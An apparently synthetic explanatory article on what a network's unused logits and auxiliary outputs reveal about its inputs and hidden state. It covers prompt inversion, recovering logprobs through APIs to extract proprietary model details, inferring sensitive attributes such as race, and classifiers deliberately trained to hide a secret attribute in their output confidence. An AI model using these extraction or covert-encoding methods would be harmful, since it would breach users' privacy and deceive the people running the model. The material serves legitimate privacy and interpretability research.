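# What auxiliary outputs and unused logits reveal about a network's hidden knowledge

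## Outputs, hidden states and what one can tell about the other

A neural network computes many more numbers than its user reads. An image classifier scores every category it has, including those that don't apply. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, gives a probability to every word it could produce next, but the user sees only one word. The unread numbers can carry information that nobody meant to reveal, such as a detail of the input, a trace of the training data, the size of the model, or the wording of a hidden instruction. This is usually called leakage. It could help outsiders inspect a model whose inner workings they can't see, but it could also help them learn things that the model's owner or users would rather keep private.

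How much leaks depends mostly on a short piece of arithmetic at the very end of the network, simple enough to do by hand.

### A digit classifier and a language model

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) uses a very small classifier. Its input is a 28-by-28-pixel image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, given as a list of 784 numbers. Two layers of 256 units each transform the list, and a final layer turns the resulting 256 numbers into 13 scores.

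Everything before the final layer is the backbone. The 256 numbers that the backbone passes on are the hidden state, written h; vectors from earlier layers are intermediate states. The final layer is the head, usually a single matrix W, and each raw score it produces is a logit. A logit is just a weighted sum of the entries of h, with one row of W supplying the weights. In symbols, z = Wh, where z is the list of logits. (Some heads also add a fixed constant to each logit, which makes no difference to the argument.)

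Ten of the 13 logits stand for the digits 0 to 9. No training label refers to the other three. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement as two heads on one backbone, a task head and a "ghost" head, which share only the hidden state. The ghost outputs still change while the network learns its digits, because the backbone changes.

To get probabilities, the network applies the softmax function to the logits:

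p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Two logits of 2 and −1 give probabilities of about 95% and 5% at T = 1, and about 73% and 27% at T = 3. A logprob is the logarithm of one of these probabilities, and some commercial services return probabilities in this form.

The relative sizes of the small probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers reflect what it has learned about which things resemble each other. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a BMW, which a good classifier will almost never mistake for a garbage truck, but will mistake for a carrot far less often still. The paper's method, distillation, trains one network (the student) to match the full probability distribution of another (the teacher). The teacher's distribution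 is called a soft label, and raising the temperature makes its small probabilities count for more in training. On the MNIST test set, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20.

Then they removed every 3 from the images that the student saw, so it could learn about threes only from the teacher's scores on other digits. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly. When the experimenters raised the constant added to the "3" logit to the value that worked best on the test set, the student got 98.6% of the threes right.

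A language model has the same structure but a far larger head. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its backbone, nearly always a transformer, produces a hidden state for the latest position, and its head, the unembedding matrix, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the hidden state has 768 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again, so it computes a hundred complete sets of logits for a reply of a hundred tokens.

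### What goes unread, and what it may reveal

Suppose a model answers "Yes" when asked whether a picture contains a blue sphere. The probability of "No" belongs to an answer the model didn't give. The score for "metal" is an off-task logit, because training gave that output a meaning, but one irrelevant to this question. An auxiliary logit, such as one of the three extras on the digit classifier, has no meaning for any question.

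Training affects these logits differently. It directly adjusts the logits of answers that compete with the right one, though Hinton and colleagues warn that it leaves very negative logits almost unconstrained, so those may be noisy. An off-task logit has weights tuned to cases where its token would be the right output. An auxiliary logit's weights usually keep their random initial values, so it mixes everything in the hidden state indiscriminately. This makes it rather useful for finding out what else the hidden state contains.

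Outputs may leak information about the input, the training data, the model itself, or knowledge that the model does not state, and each requires different evidence. A single output can reveal a fact about the input, such as that a pictured sphere is metal, and whoever made the picture can check it. Whether a given document was in the training data is a fact about the weights, so a reader has to compare the model's response to that document with an estimate of how it would have responded without training on it. The width of the hidden state can be inferred only from a pattern across many outputs. Unstated knowledge, such as the right answer to a question that the model answered wrongly, is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that a number tracks the right answer rather than something correlated with it.

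### The argument and its premises

The basic case that outputs leak has a few steps:

1. The logits are a matrix W times the hidden state h.
2. h holds more than the task needs.
3. W does not erase the surplus.
4. So a reader of the logits can recover it.

For example, a network might have the hidden state h = (2, −1, 3) and a head with two task logits that copy the first two coordinates, giving 2 and −1. The third coordinate could be 3 or 300 without changing either logit, so the third premise fails here and the outputs reveal nothing about that coordinate. If the head also has an auxiliary logit that sums all three coordinates, that logit is 4. A reader who knows the weights can then subtract 2 and −1 from 4 to recover the third coordinate, 3.

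The first premise, that the head is linear, holds for nearly all current language models. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, note that designs with very different hidden layers all end with a single linear map followed by a softmax. However, language models normalise the vector just before the unembedding, dividing it by its own scale. The argument's h is the vector after that step, so it does not retain the vector's original length.

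A digit classifier needs only the information that separates the ten digits, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that it will discard the rest, such as the slant and thickness of the strokes. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) add in *What do your logits know?* that transformers have connections that carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, which tends to preserve information. A general-purpose model also has to be able to answer questions that nobody has asked yet.

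Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at a language model's last position. Some weight settings are exceptions, but random initialization followed by ordinary gradient training reaches them with probability zero. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. So the hidden state identifies the entire prompt, which is far more information than predicting one token requires.

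The theorem is narrower than it seems, though. It assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, and the proof does not cover models whose weights have been rounded to save memory. It also doesn't cover the digit classifier, whose units turn every negative number into zero and can therefore give the same output for different inputs. Even when the answer is unique, it may be very hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm needs the states at every position of the prompt, and they leave an efficient method that uses only the last state to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to computing the answer, not to whether one exists.

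The third premise depends partly on the number of outputs. If W has full column rank, meaning that it maps no direction of h to zero, then the logits determine h completely, and a reader who knows W can recover it as h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz. This requires at least as many outputs as h has entries. With fewer, the reader gets only one weighted sum of those entries per output. The digit classifier gives at most 13 such sums of a 256-dimensional state. Li and colleagues derive the same limit for their ghost head, where the number of extra outputs caps the rank of whatever passes through it. Multiple-choice questions limit the reader in the same way. In the four-option tests of *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026), the answer scores depend on at most four directions, out of a total of between 2,047 and 4,095.

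A language model's full output has more than enough logits to recover the hidden state, with tens of thousands of them for a few thousand hidden dimensions or fewer. But the unembedding matrix can have full rank and still shrink some directions to almost nothing. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, measured how strongly GPT-2's unembedding amplifies each of its 768 directions and found a sharp drop to nearly zero at around the 755th. A reader could still recover the hidden state along the last dozen or so directions from exact logits, but probably not from rounded ones.

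Directions in the final hidden state that the unembedding amplifies only weakly can still affect a model's predictions. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, altered the final states of ten open-weight models along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. The logits as a whole moved less than under random changes of the same length, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much on average. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, the choice between "cup" and "glass" can depend on a small difference between two logits, and the weakly amplified directions account for a large share of such differences. Someone who sees only the leading candidates may therefore still detect the effect of a direction that barely changes the logits across the vocabulary.

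Most readers see a network's probabilities rather than its logits. Softmax loses only a constant shared by all the logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. The difference between two logprobs still equals the difference between the corresponding logits (at T = 1). In the worked example, a reader who sees only the probabilities of all three outputs learns that the first logit exceeds the second by 3 and that the auxiliary logit exceeds the first by 2. The state (3, 0, 2) fits those facts as well as (2, −1, 3) does, since its logits are 3, 0 and 5, each higher by exactly 1. A fourth output that copies the third coordinate would let the reader tell the two states apart.

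In general, recovering a hidden state h with D dimensions takes D + 1 logprobs. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) proved in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that D differences between logprobs are a linear transformation of h, and that they preserve all the information in h if the transformation has full rank. In practice, they used D + 100 randomly chosen tokens because some tokens have nearly redundant rows.

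This also explains why a reader can often do without W. Anyone who can query the model can collect outputs for inputs whose properties they already know and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts those properties from the outputs. A linear probe learns its own weights, so an unknown but invertible matrix between it and h does not, in principle, limit what it can predict. Fedzechkina and colleagues used this method to recover image details that were unrelated to the question the model was asked.

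The logits are a fixed function of h, so no output, auxiliary or otherwise, can contain information about the input that h lacks. If the backbone has discarded the slant of a digit, for example, extra logits can't recover it. But outputs also carry information about the model, because W shapes every one of them, so a reader who collects many outputs learns about W as well as about each h.

### The softmax bottleneck

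A language model's vocabulary is much larger than the width D of its hidden state. A matrix whose rows are the logits from different prompts has rank at most D, however many prompts it includes, because every row is a linear combination of the same D columns of W. GPT-2 returns 50,257 logits, and at most 768 of them can vary independently.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) introduced the term for this constraint and treated it as a defect. If D is too small compared with the complexity of real language, the model's probabilities must be wrong in some context, however well it has trained. Godey and Artzi show, however, that two hidden dimensions are enough, in theory, to give the most likely next token its correct probability to any desired precision, though the model can't set all 50,257 probabilities freely.

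The language model's head expands the hidden state from 768 numbers to 50,257, so the name, which suggests a narrowing, is a little misleading for someone reading the outputs. The digit classifier does narrow at the end, from 256 numbers to 10 or 13. A language model's output is highly redundant, so a modest sample of logprobs can substitute for the rest. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) observed that the D-dimensional space a model's outputs occupy also works as a signature of the model, and used it to estimate the hidden width of a commercial system.

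### Recoverable is not the same as used

In the earlier example, h = (2, −1, 3), setting the third coordinate to zero lowers the auxiliary logit from 4 to 1. The task logits stay at 2 and −1, so the network gives the same answer with the same confidence. A reader could recover the third coordinate, but the network did not use it for its task, since changing it had no effect on the network's behaviour there. A probe tests only whether information is recoverable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a state can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

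Real models show the same gap, though less clearly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies a language model that judges statements true or false, and a probe that reads truth from the model's internal states. The experimenters split those states into many separate features and deleted some. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. Yet the probe-only deletions disturbed the probe's own reading most. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar separation in two other small models, where the features behind a probe's score hardly overlap with those that drive the text.

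Showing that a model uses a signal in its hidden state requires changing the signal and observing what the model does. For a robot-control model with a readable signal for the height of a mug, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) proposes writing a greater height into the model's state and checking whether the arm moves as if the mug were at that height.

A model's answers can also depend heavily on parts of its hidden states that barely show in a vocabulary readout. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied the "dark space" of intermediate states, the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. They gave models passages containing a planted false fact and checked whether the model preferred the passage's answer to the one it had learned in training. Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer 88% of the time. When they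 shuffled the dark components between positions in four consecutive layers, the figure fell to 22%, while recall of ordinary facts about cities hardly changed. A control shuffle in other directions, matched for general damage, left it at 81%. The effect was much weaker in a Llama model, where the figure fell from 83% to 65%. Later layers can turn a dark component into a visible one, so these results are not evidence that the information is missing from the final logits.

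Stolfo and colleagues found neurons at the end of the network that write almost exclusively into directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Their output lengthens the hidden-state vector, so the normalisation step shrinks everything else in it. The model becomes less confident, while its ranking of tokens barely changes.

Even recoverability needs careful interpretation, because it depends on the probe. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an unresolved dispute: a powerful probe may succeed because of its own capacity, and a weak one may miss information that is there. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) applies one remedy by training the same probe on a control task that it can solve only by memorising, and subtracting that score. Failure is less informative than success. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a failed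 probe is poor evidence that the information is absent, since a better probe might have found it.

### Levels of access

How much of this matters for a deployed model depends on what the reader can see. A reader who sees only text gets one token per step, which in the worked example is only the name of the first class. The reader can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but a token with a one-in-a-million probability will take about a million tries to appear once.

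Many services also return the logprobs of the top few tokens. According to Fedzechkina and colleagues, Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models expose the top 20. That is far fewer than D + 1, so a single response reveals only part of the hidden state. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all the logits, and vLLM, a popular program for serving models, can expose any number of them to callers. For most purposes, having all the logits is close to having h.

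Reading hidden states directly normally requires having the weights, though Nikolaou and colleagues mention accidental routes, such as a leak of the intermediate results that a server stores to speed up generation. Someone with this access usually has the intermediate states too, including any information that later layers discard.

The boundaries between these levels are not firm. Some services let callers block or favour particular words by adding a bonus to the logits of chosen tokens. Finlayson and colleagues showed that a caller can use the bonus to push any token into the few top tokens the service shows, read its probability, and then calculate what the probability would have been without the bonus. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the service shows five per call, recovering one complete output takes about 20,000 calls.

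## What a model's logits reveal about an input beyond the question asked

A network's outputs can reveal more about an input than the task requires only if the network keeps that extra information and its output head passes some of it on. The best-known early evidence concerns only whether networks keep the information.

### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, coined the term "overlearning" for when a model trained for a simple objective also learns to distinguish sensitive attributes that aren't part of that objective. They trained a small network to classify gender in UTKFace, a set of more than 23,000 face photographs labeled with age, gender and race, and it was right 90% of the time. They then trained a second network to predict race from the 64 numbers that the first network passes to its head. The second network was right 62% of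 the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race.

They did the same with a gender classifier for photographs of 500 people, and the second network identified the person correctly 34% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. They also applied the method to text, using a model that estimates the age of a tweet's author, and identified the author from among 151 users 38% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing.

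Race and gender are barely associated in the photographs, so information about one reveals little about the other. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.035 for gender and race and 0.044 for gender and identity. In some of the other tasks, the labels are more closely related. One task uses the hidden state of a model that separates indoor from outdoor scenes to predict the exact type of scene, which is close to a finer version of the same label.

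Song and Shmatikov also trained four gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and then showed them faces of four races. The second network still identified race correctly 61 to 62% of the time in every case, almost the same as before. A network that has seen only White faces can't have learned what distinguishes them from other faces, so "overlearning" is a slightly misleading name. More likely, the network builds a general description of a face and keeps the parts that gender doesn't require. Song and Shmatikov's explanation is similar. They found that the early layers of a gender classifier and a race classifier end up much alike, and they conjecture that varied training data pushes a network towards general features.

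Song and Shmatikov tested two kinds of "censoring" that a network's owner might use to remove the attribute. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the attribute from the hidden state while the main network learns to make it fail. The other method adds a penalty for the estimated amount of information that the hidden state carries about the attribute. Either method lowered the accuracy of predicting race from 62% to 53%, still well above guessing. Censoring also made the main network much less accurate on some tasks. The adversarial method cut the tweet model's accuracy from 76% to 58%. Stronger censoring didn't reliably hide the attribute better, and on the face photographs a stronger adversarial setting made race easier to predict.

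An attacker can also partly undo the censoring by training an uncensored model and learning a map from the censored states to that model's states. This raised the accuracy of inferring race back up to 59%. Both censoring methods also need labelled examples of the attribute, so neither can remove race from a model whose training faces are all of one race.

Song and Shmatikov conclude that overlearning may be intrinsic to some tasks. That seems right for faces, but their indoor–outdoor model is a counterexample. The information penalty cut accuracy at inferring scene type from 31% to 2%, about the level of guessing, and cut accuracy on the main task by less than two percentage points. So censoring sometimes works, at least against the attacks they tried.

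All of this concerns the hidden state, however. Someone who sees only the gender classifier's output has two scores, not 64 numbers.

### From two logits to several hundred

Fedzechkina and colleagues tested the second half of the argument by varying how many logits their probes received. They used three open-weight vision-language models, which take images and text as input: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-v1.6-7B. Every prompt asked whether an object was in the image and told the model to reply in one word. The probes used the logits for that word.

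Most of the evidence comes from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes containing three to ten simple objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. The experimenters took 2,400 scenes and asked about each object using the shortest description that picks it out. "Cylinder" is enough if there is only one, but a scene with several grey cubes may need "gray rubber cube". About 73% of the descriptions were one adjective and a noun. The experimenters also asked about absent objects and made noisy or blurred copies of the scenes.

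The smallest set of logits held only the scores for "yes" and "no". The next added variants such as "Yes" and "NO", 10 to 13 tokens in all. Larger sets held the tokens that had scored highest anywhere in the training data, in multiples of L, the number of layers in the model (between 33 and 41). Linear probes learned to read each attribute on 80% of the images, and the experimenters tested them on images that the probes had not seen. For Qwen, the results for the object in the question were these, along with the average error in counting the other objects:

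| What the probe reads | Material (chance 50%) | Size (chance 50%) | Position on a 3×3 grid (chance 11%) | Error in number of other objects (baseline 2.00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" logits | 50% | 56% | 11% | 1.78 |
| All variants of yes and no | 57% | 65% | 13% | 1.67 |
| L logits | 62% | 73% | 18% | 1.51 |
| 2L logits | 71% | 81% | 25% | 1.27 |
| 5L logits | 80% | 84% | 31% | 0.99 |
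| 15L logits | 82% | 87% | 35% | 0.84 |
| Best hidden layer | 84% | 89% | 37% | 0.60 |

Two logits contain almost no information about what the object is made of. With 15L logits, roughly 500 to 600, a probe predicts the object's properties nearly as well as a probe on the model's best hidden layer. That is far fewer than the D + 1 logprobs needed to recover the whole hidden state, which isn't necessary for learning a single fact. The other two models followed the same pattern. With 2L logits, the probes predicted size correctly 77% of the time for LLaVA and 72% for Llama.

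The scores for shape and colour were higher, but they are weaker evidence of what the logits reveal about the image. Every prompt names the object's shape, and a prompt about a "yellow sphere" names the colour too, so a probe that predicts "yellow" may be picking up the question rather than the image. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore left shape out and scored colour, material and size separately for prompts that mentioned the attribute and prompts that didn't. Probes read mentioned attributes more accurately, but they also read unmentioned ones better than chance from the yes/no variants alone, and with high accuracy from about L/2 logits (fewer than 21). So if someone asks whether the image contains a blue cylinder, the logits behind the one-word answer also give a good indication of whether the cylinder is large or small.

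The logits revealed less about objects that the question didn't concern. The experimenters tried to predict which colours, shapes, materials and sizes occurred among the background objects. For Qwen, predictions of two of the four properties were at or near chance even with 15L logits, although the hidden state held some information about them. The final logits seem to favour information about the object in question, including details of it that the question didn't ask for.

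Image noise is a useful comparison because it should affect the answer. On 1,000 photographs that did contain the object, LLaVA's average probability of "yes" fell from 84% to 3% under the strongest Gaussian noise. But the "yes" and "no" logits are a poor guide to the noise level. They reduced the error in estimating the noise level by less than a quarter in all three models on the CLEVR scenes, and by 11 to 38% across models on photographs. A low "yes" score could mean that the picture is noisy or that the object is absent, and two logits aren't enough to distinguish these cases. For Qwen, the full set of yes/no variants cut the error on the CLEVR scenes by 90%.

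The second image set, MSCOCO, consists of ordinary photographs labelled with 80 object categories. The probes predicted whether a person was in the photograph when the question was about something else. With two logits they were at chance, 50%. With 2L logits they reached 73 to 84%, depending on the model, and with 10L to 13L they reached 90 to 92%. Probes on the best hidden layer reached 93 to 94%.

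### Comparison with the tuned lens

An interpretability researcher with the model's weights can also use the tuned lens to summarize the model's internal states compactly. For each layer, the tuned lens learns a matrix and a constant that turn the intermediate state into an approximation of the final one, then applies the unembedding matrix. This gives a score for any token, such as "yes", at every layer. Following two tokens through L layers gives 2L numbers, so Fedzechkina and colleagues could compare this trajectory with the same number of final logits.

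Although the trajectory draws on every layer, it mostly revealed no more about the object in question than the final logits did. In Qwen, a linear probe read size correctly 81% of the time from either source, and material 69% of the time from the trajectory against 71% from the logits. Results for the background were mixed. The trajectory gave a better count of the other objects in Qwen (an error of 1.13 against 1.27) and a worse one in Llama (1.32 against 1.18). When the experimenters followed all the yes/no variants through the layers, the trajectories in Qwen revealed more about the background than even 15L final logits, but those in Llama mostly revealed less.

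The near-tie matters because computing a trajectory requires the weights, while a user can read the final scores directly from a server that returns enough logprobs.

Most commercial services return far fewer logits, though. To imitate a service that shows the top 20, the experimenters kept only those logits and set the rest equal to the smallest of them. The probes got much worse. For Qwen, even with 15L token positions to make up for the missing logits, accuracy fell from 82% to 61% on material and from 87% to 67% on size. Detection of an unmentioned person in the photographs fell from 92% to 58%. These figures are still above chance, but anyone relying on a single reply would often be wrong. Training such a probe takes few queries. On two of the CLEVR attributes, probes beat chance after about 100 queries and stopped improving much after about 5,000.

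### Classifiers with few outputs

A good objection to generalizing from this is that many deployed classifiers have a handful of outputs, and ordinary ones seem to leak very little.

Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021), in *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, mainly studied classifiers deliberately trained to hide a second answer in their output, but they also tested ordinary classifiers for comparison. One of these detected smiles in photographs of celebrities with 92% accuracy. A second network used its raw scores to predict whether the person's mouth was open, with 79.6% accuracy. Knowing only whether the person was smiling would give 77.5% accuracy, because 38.9% of the people in the training set were smiling with their mouths open and 38.6% were not smiling and had their mouths closed. Malekzadeh and colleagues conclude that a standard binary classifier's output reveals no more about other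 attributes than one could already infer from how the attributes correlate in the data.

They also trained a gender classifier on UTKFace, the same face dataset Song and Shmatikov used to infer race. Predicting race (here only White or non-White) from the classifier's output was about as accurate as random guessing. The two papers used different networks and race categories, so the comparison is inexact. Still, it suggests that a gender classifier's hidden state can contain information about race that is lost at the head.

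The rank argument predicts this. After softmax, a two-class classifier outputs only one independent number, because its two probabilities add up to 1. Race can affect that number only by changing the classifier's confidence, for example if its confidence about gender were lower for faces from one group. Training limits the number further, because the usual loss function favors outputs close to 0 or 1. Malekzadeh and colleagues point out that an output of exactly (0, 1, 0, 0) can't carry information about anything but the predicted class.

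A classifier with many categories behaves differently. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to rebuild images from the 1,000 category outputs of AlexNet, an image classifier. The rebuilt images were blurry but had the right colours and put large objects in roughly the right places. This was close to showing leakage from logits, though the only earlier mention of such leakage that Song and Shmatikov knew of was an aside in the acknowledgments of a 2017 paper.

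Correct colours in a rebuilt image are weak evidence that the class scores carry colour information, because a network that has seen many photographs can guess that grass is green. Their networks often coloured grass and sky correctly even when rebuilding images from features computed on greyscale copies. So they changed a red apple in a photograph to green and then to blue. They report that the second network could still recover the colour precisely from the class scores, including the blue, which it couldn't have guessed from prior knowledge of apples.

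Setting the five largest scores to zero hardly harmed the rebuilt images, while keeping only those five lost most of the information. Much as in distillation, most of the information was in the scores for categories that the picture didn't show.

### How far width explains the difference

If leakage depends mainly on width, it should rise as a classifier gets more outputs. Malekzadeh and colleagues trained ordinary age classifiers with two, three, four and five age groups and tried to tell White from non-White faces using the scores. Accuracy was 62.4%, 66.0%, 66.9% and 67.0%, where always guessing the more common label would give about 58%. Accuracy rose as expected, but the rise is small and has another possible cause. A classifier with five age groups gives more information about age than one with two, which would by itself help predict race if the two are related in these photographs.

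The vision-language results are better evidence, because Fedzechkina and colleagues changed only the number of logits given to the probe and kept the model, image and question the same. In Qwen, accuracy on material rose from 50% with two logits to 82% with 15L. The two-logit result also agrees with the results from the binary classifiers, even though a small face network is very different from a general-purpose model with billions of weights. The studies don't really conflict, because both the small classifier and the large model can hold plenty of surplus information, very little of which is visible to a reader with only one or two numbers.

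A narrow output can still leak information about the input. A single real number can in principle carry any amount of information, and classifiers have been deliberately trained to encode a second attribute in a single probability. An ordinary narrow output leaks little because it has little room for extra information and training doesn't encourage the network to put any there.

None of the probe results show that a model used the information it leaked, either. A probe can recover the size of the cylinder, for example, but Fedzechkina and colleagues say that the leaked attributes don't in practice change the probability of "yes" or "no".

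### What else the probes could be reading

A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common category. Malekzadeh and colleagues identified men and women with 76% accuracy using an ordinary hair-colour classifier, a modest gain because 66% of the photographs showed women. They also predicted whether a photograph was labelled "attractive" with 61% accuracy, when 60% of the photographs had that label. Fedzechkina and colleagues avoid this problem by using balanced accuracy, which averages the score over the categories, so always guessing the most common one gives no advantage.

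If a linear probe succeeds on new images using 80 logits, its success probably comes from information in the logits rather than from the probe itself, so the probe's power matters mainly for negative results. Song and Shmatikov found that an earlier paper had overstated how well censoring worked because it tested the censoring with logistic regression, which is less powerful than the network used to do the censoring. The negative results for binary classifiers are probably not due to a weak probe, because Malekzadeh and colleagues used a three-layer network.

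A harder problem is that a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the attribute. In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the logits for the first token of a vision-language model's reply, to detect prompts that the model ought to refuse or question. For LLaVA, a probe detected attempts to elicit harmful content with 90.1% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 89.8% when trained on the text alone, as encoded by CLIP, a simpler model that turns images and texts into vectors.

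The harmful prompts often contained phrases such as "without leaving a trace", which the harmless ones lacked, so a probe could do well even if the model had not recognized the danger. Another task used questions that contradict the picture, such as one about three cats when there are two. Nobody can spot these reliably without seeing the picture, yet the text-only probe got 85% right, against 92% for LLaVA's logits. Zhao and colleagues accept that their datasets are biased and suggest correcting this by asking two similar questions about one image, only one of which has an answer.

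The same worry applies to some results from Fedzechkina and colleagues, who compare their probes with chance but not with a probe that sees only the prompt. In their scenes, the prompt's wording contains information about the background objects. The prompt "cylinder" means that there is only one cylinder, which is more likely in a scene with few objects. "Gray rubber cube" implies that at least one other object resembles the target. So part of the apparent ability to count background objects may come from the prompt's wording.

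The problem is more serious with photographs. A question about skis or a tennis racket already makes it likely that a person is in the picture, so the logits could reflect the skis rather than the person. It is unclear how much of the 90% this explains, but a text-only probe would be an easy way to find out.

The results for unmentioned properties of the object are the strongest evidence in this group of studies that logits carry information about an image that the question didn't ask for. For example, the words "blue cylinder" don't indicate the cylinder's size, and because the scenes are artificial, a probe can't guess it from what such objects are usually like in the real world.

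### Vectors that a system stores

Some systems save a vector from inside the model for later use, such as searching documents or monitoring performance. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied what such vectors reveal about hospital patients. They had Llama-3.1-8B summarize patients' stays from clinical notes, without supplying the patient's recorded race as a separate field. They then tried to predict the recorded race from two vectors: the model's state at the last token of the prompt, and the average of its states over the whole prompt. The test set contained equal numbers from five groups, so guessing would give 20% accuracy.

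Probes identified race correctly about 23% of the time from the last-token state and about 32% of the time from the average over tokens. The model computes the logits for its first word from the last-token state, so a reader of those logits would probably learn very little about race, even with the entire vocabulary. This signal is weak compared with the one for cylinder size in the vision-language models. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation of the gap between the probes, that a long clinical note may spread its hints about race over many tokens, and the average collects them while the last token doesn't.

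An updated form of adversarial censoring, applied to the last-token state, reduced probe accuracy on that vector to 20 or 21%, which is indistinguishable from guessing, while the summaries kept most of their quality. A linear probe on the averaged state still scored 32%, and the best version of censoring aimed at that state only lowered this to 31%. After 800 more training steps, a nonlinear probe on the last-token state was back at about 23%. Telling the model to be neutral about demographics also failed to bring probe accuracy on the last-token state down to chance.

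A classifier given only the generated summaries predicted recorded race correctly about 30% of the time, and one given summaries written by doctors did equally well. So some of the information about race in the averaged vector is probably part of the medical content itself, and removing it could remove facts that the summary needs.

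## Classifiers trained to hide a second answer in their output

An ordinary two-class classifier leaks little information through its scores, but whoever trains it can make it leak more. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) compares this difference to the one security researchers draw between a side channel, which leaks by accident, and a covert channel, which someone builds on purpose.

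Someone who trains a classifier to hide a second answer chooses in advance what to hide and how to read it, while someone exploiting an accidental leak has to work out what the outputs reveal. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) studies an attacker who guesses a yes-or-no fact about a language model's private context from the ordinary text it produces. The attacker first has to query the model to learn how that fact affects its text.

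### Honest but curious

In cryptography, an "honest-but-curious" party follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn as much as possible from whatever it receives. Malekzadeh and colleagues apply the term to classifiers. In their scenario, a company trains a classifier for a harmless task, such as detecting smiles. A user runs it on a private photograph and sends back only the scores. The company never sees the photograph or the hidden state, and the user may even be able to inspect the classifier's weights. But the company also wants to learn something else about the person, such as their sex, and has trained the classifier to reveal this through the scores.

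A classifier's honesty is its test-set accuracy on the official task. Its curiosity is how accurately the company's secret decoder infers the sensitive attribute from the classifier's outputs on the same test set. Like a probe's accuracy, curiosity means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing.

The simplest construction mixes two classifiers. Suppose one predicts whether the person is smiling (y) and the other whether the person is a man (s), and each answer is rounded to 0 or 1. The company releases a single number:

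ŷ = 0.8y + 0.2s

| Output | Official answer | Secret answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not smiling | Woman |
| 0.2 | Not smiling | Man |
| 0.8 | Smiling | Woman |
| 1 | Smiling | Man |

A user who reads anything above 0.5 as a smile gets the official answer every time, while the company gets both answers. Any two unequal weights would work. With equal weights, an output of 0.5 could mean either a smiling woman or an unsmiling man.

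Malekzadeh and colleagues tested the mixture on artificial data with two unrelated attributes, and it got both right every time. When they mixed the two classifiers' unrounded outputs instead, accuracy was 99% on the official attribute and 95% on the secret one. A single linear classifier can't do this because its accuracies on the two attributes always add up to 150% on the same data, so 100% on the official attribute leaves 50% on the secret one, which is no better than chance. The mixture avoids this limit by using twice as many weights.

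However, a user who can inspect the classifier might notice that it consists of two classifiers. The method also needs at least as many outputs as the secret has possible values. Malekzadeh and colleagues therefore looked for ways to train a single standard network to classify the input and hide the secret in its output.

### Putting the secret in the confidence

One way is to add a term to the training loss:

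loss = β_y × (error on smiling) ± β_s × H(ŷ)

The error is the usual cross-entropy, which penalises low probability on the correct answer. H(ŷ) is the entropy of the output, −Σ ŷ_i log ŷ_i, which is zero when the network puts all its probability on one answer and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. The sign of the entropy term is plus for one sex and minus for the other, so training pushes the network to concentrate its probability for one group and spread it out for the other, while still giving the right answer about smiling. The two β weights set the balance between the tasks.

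For example, the classifier might give one smiling person a 95% probability of smiling and another 75%. Both count as smiles, but the entropies are 0.29 and 0.81 bits. The company only has to check whether the entropy is above a threshold.

This works only for secrets with two values. For the general case, Malekzadeh and colleagues train a small decoder network alongside the classifier. The decoder learns to predict the secret from the outputs, and the classifier learns to produce outputs from which both answers are easy to read. The classifier's loss is:

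loss = β_x H(ŷ) + β_y H(y|ŷ) + β_s H(s|ŷ)

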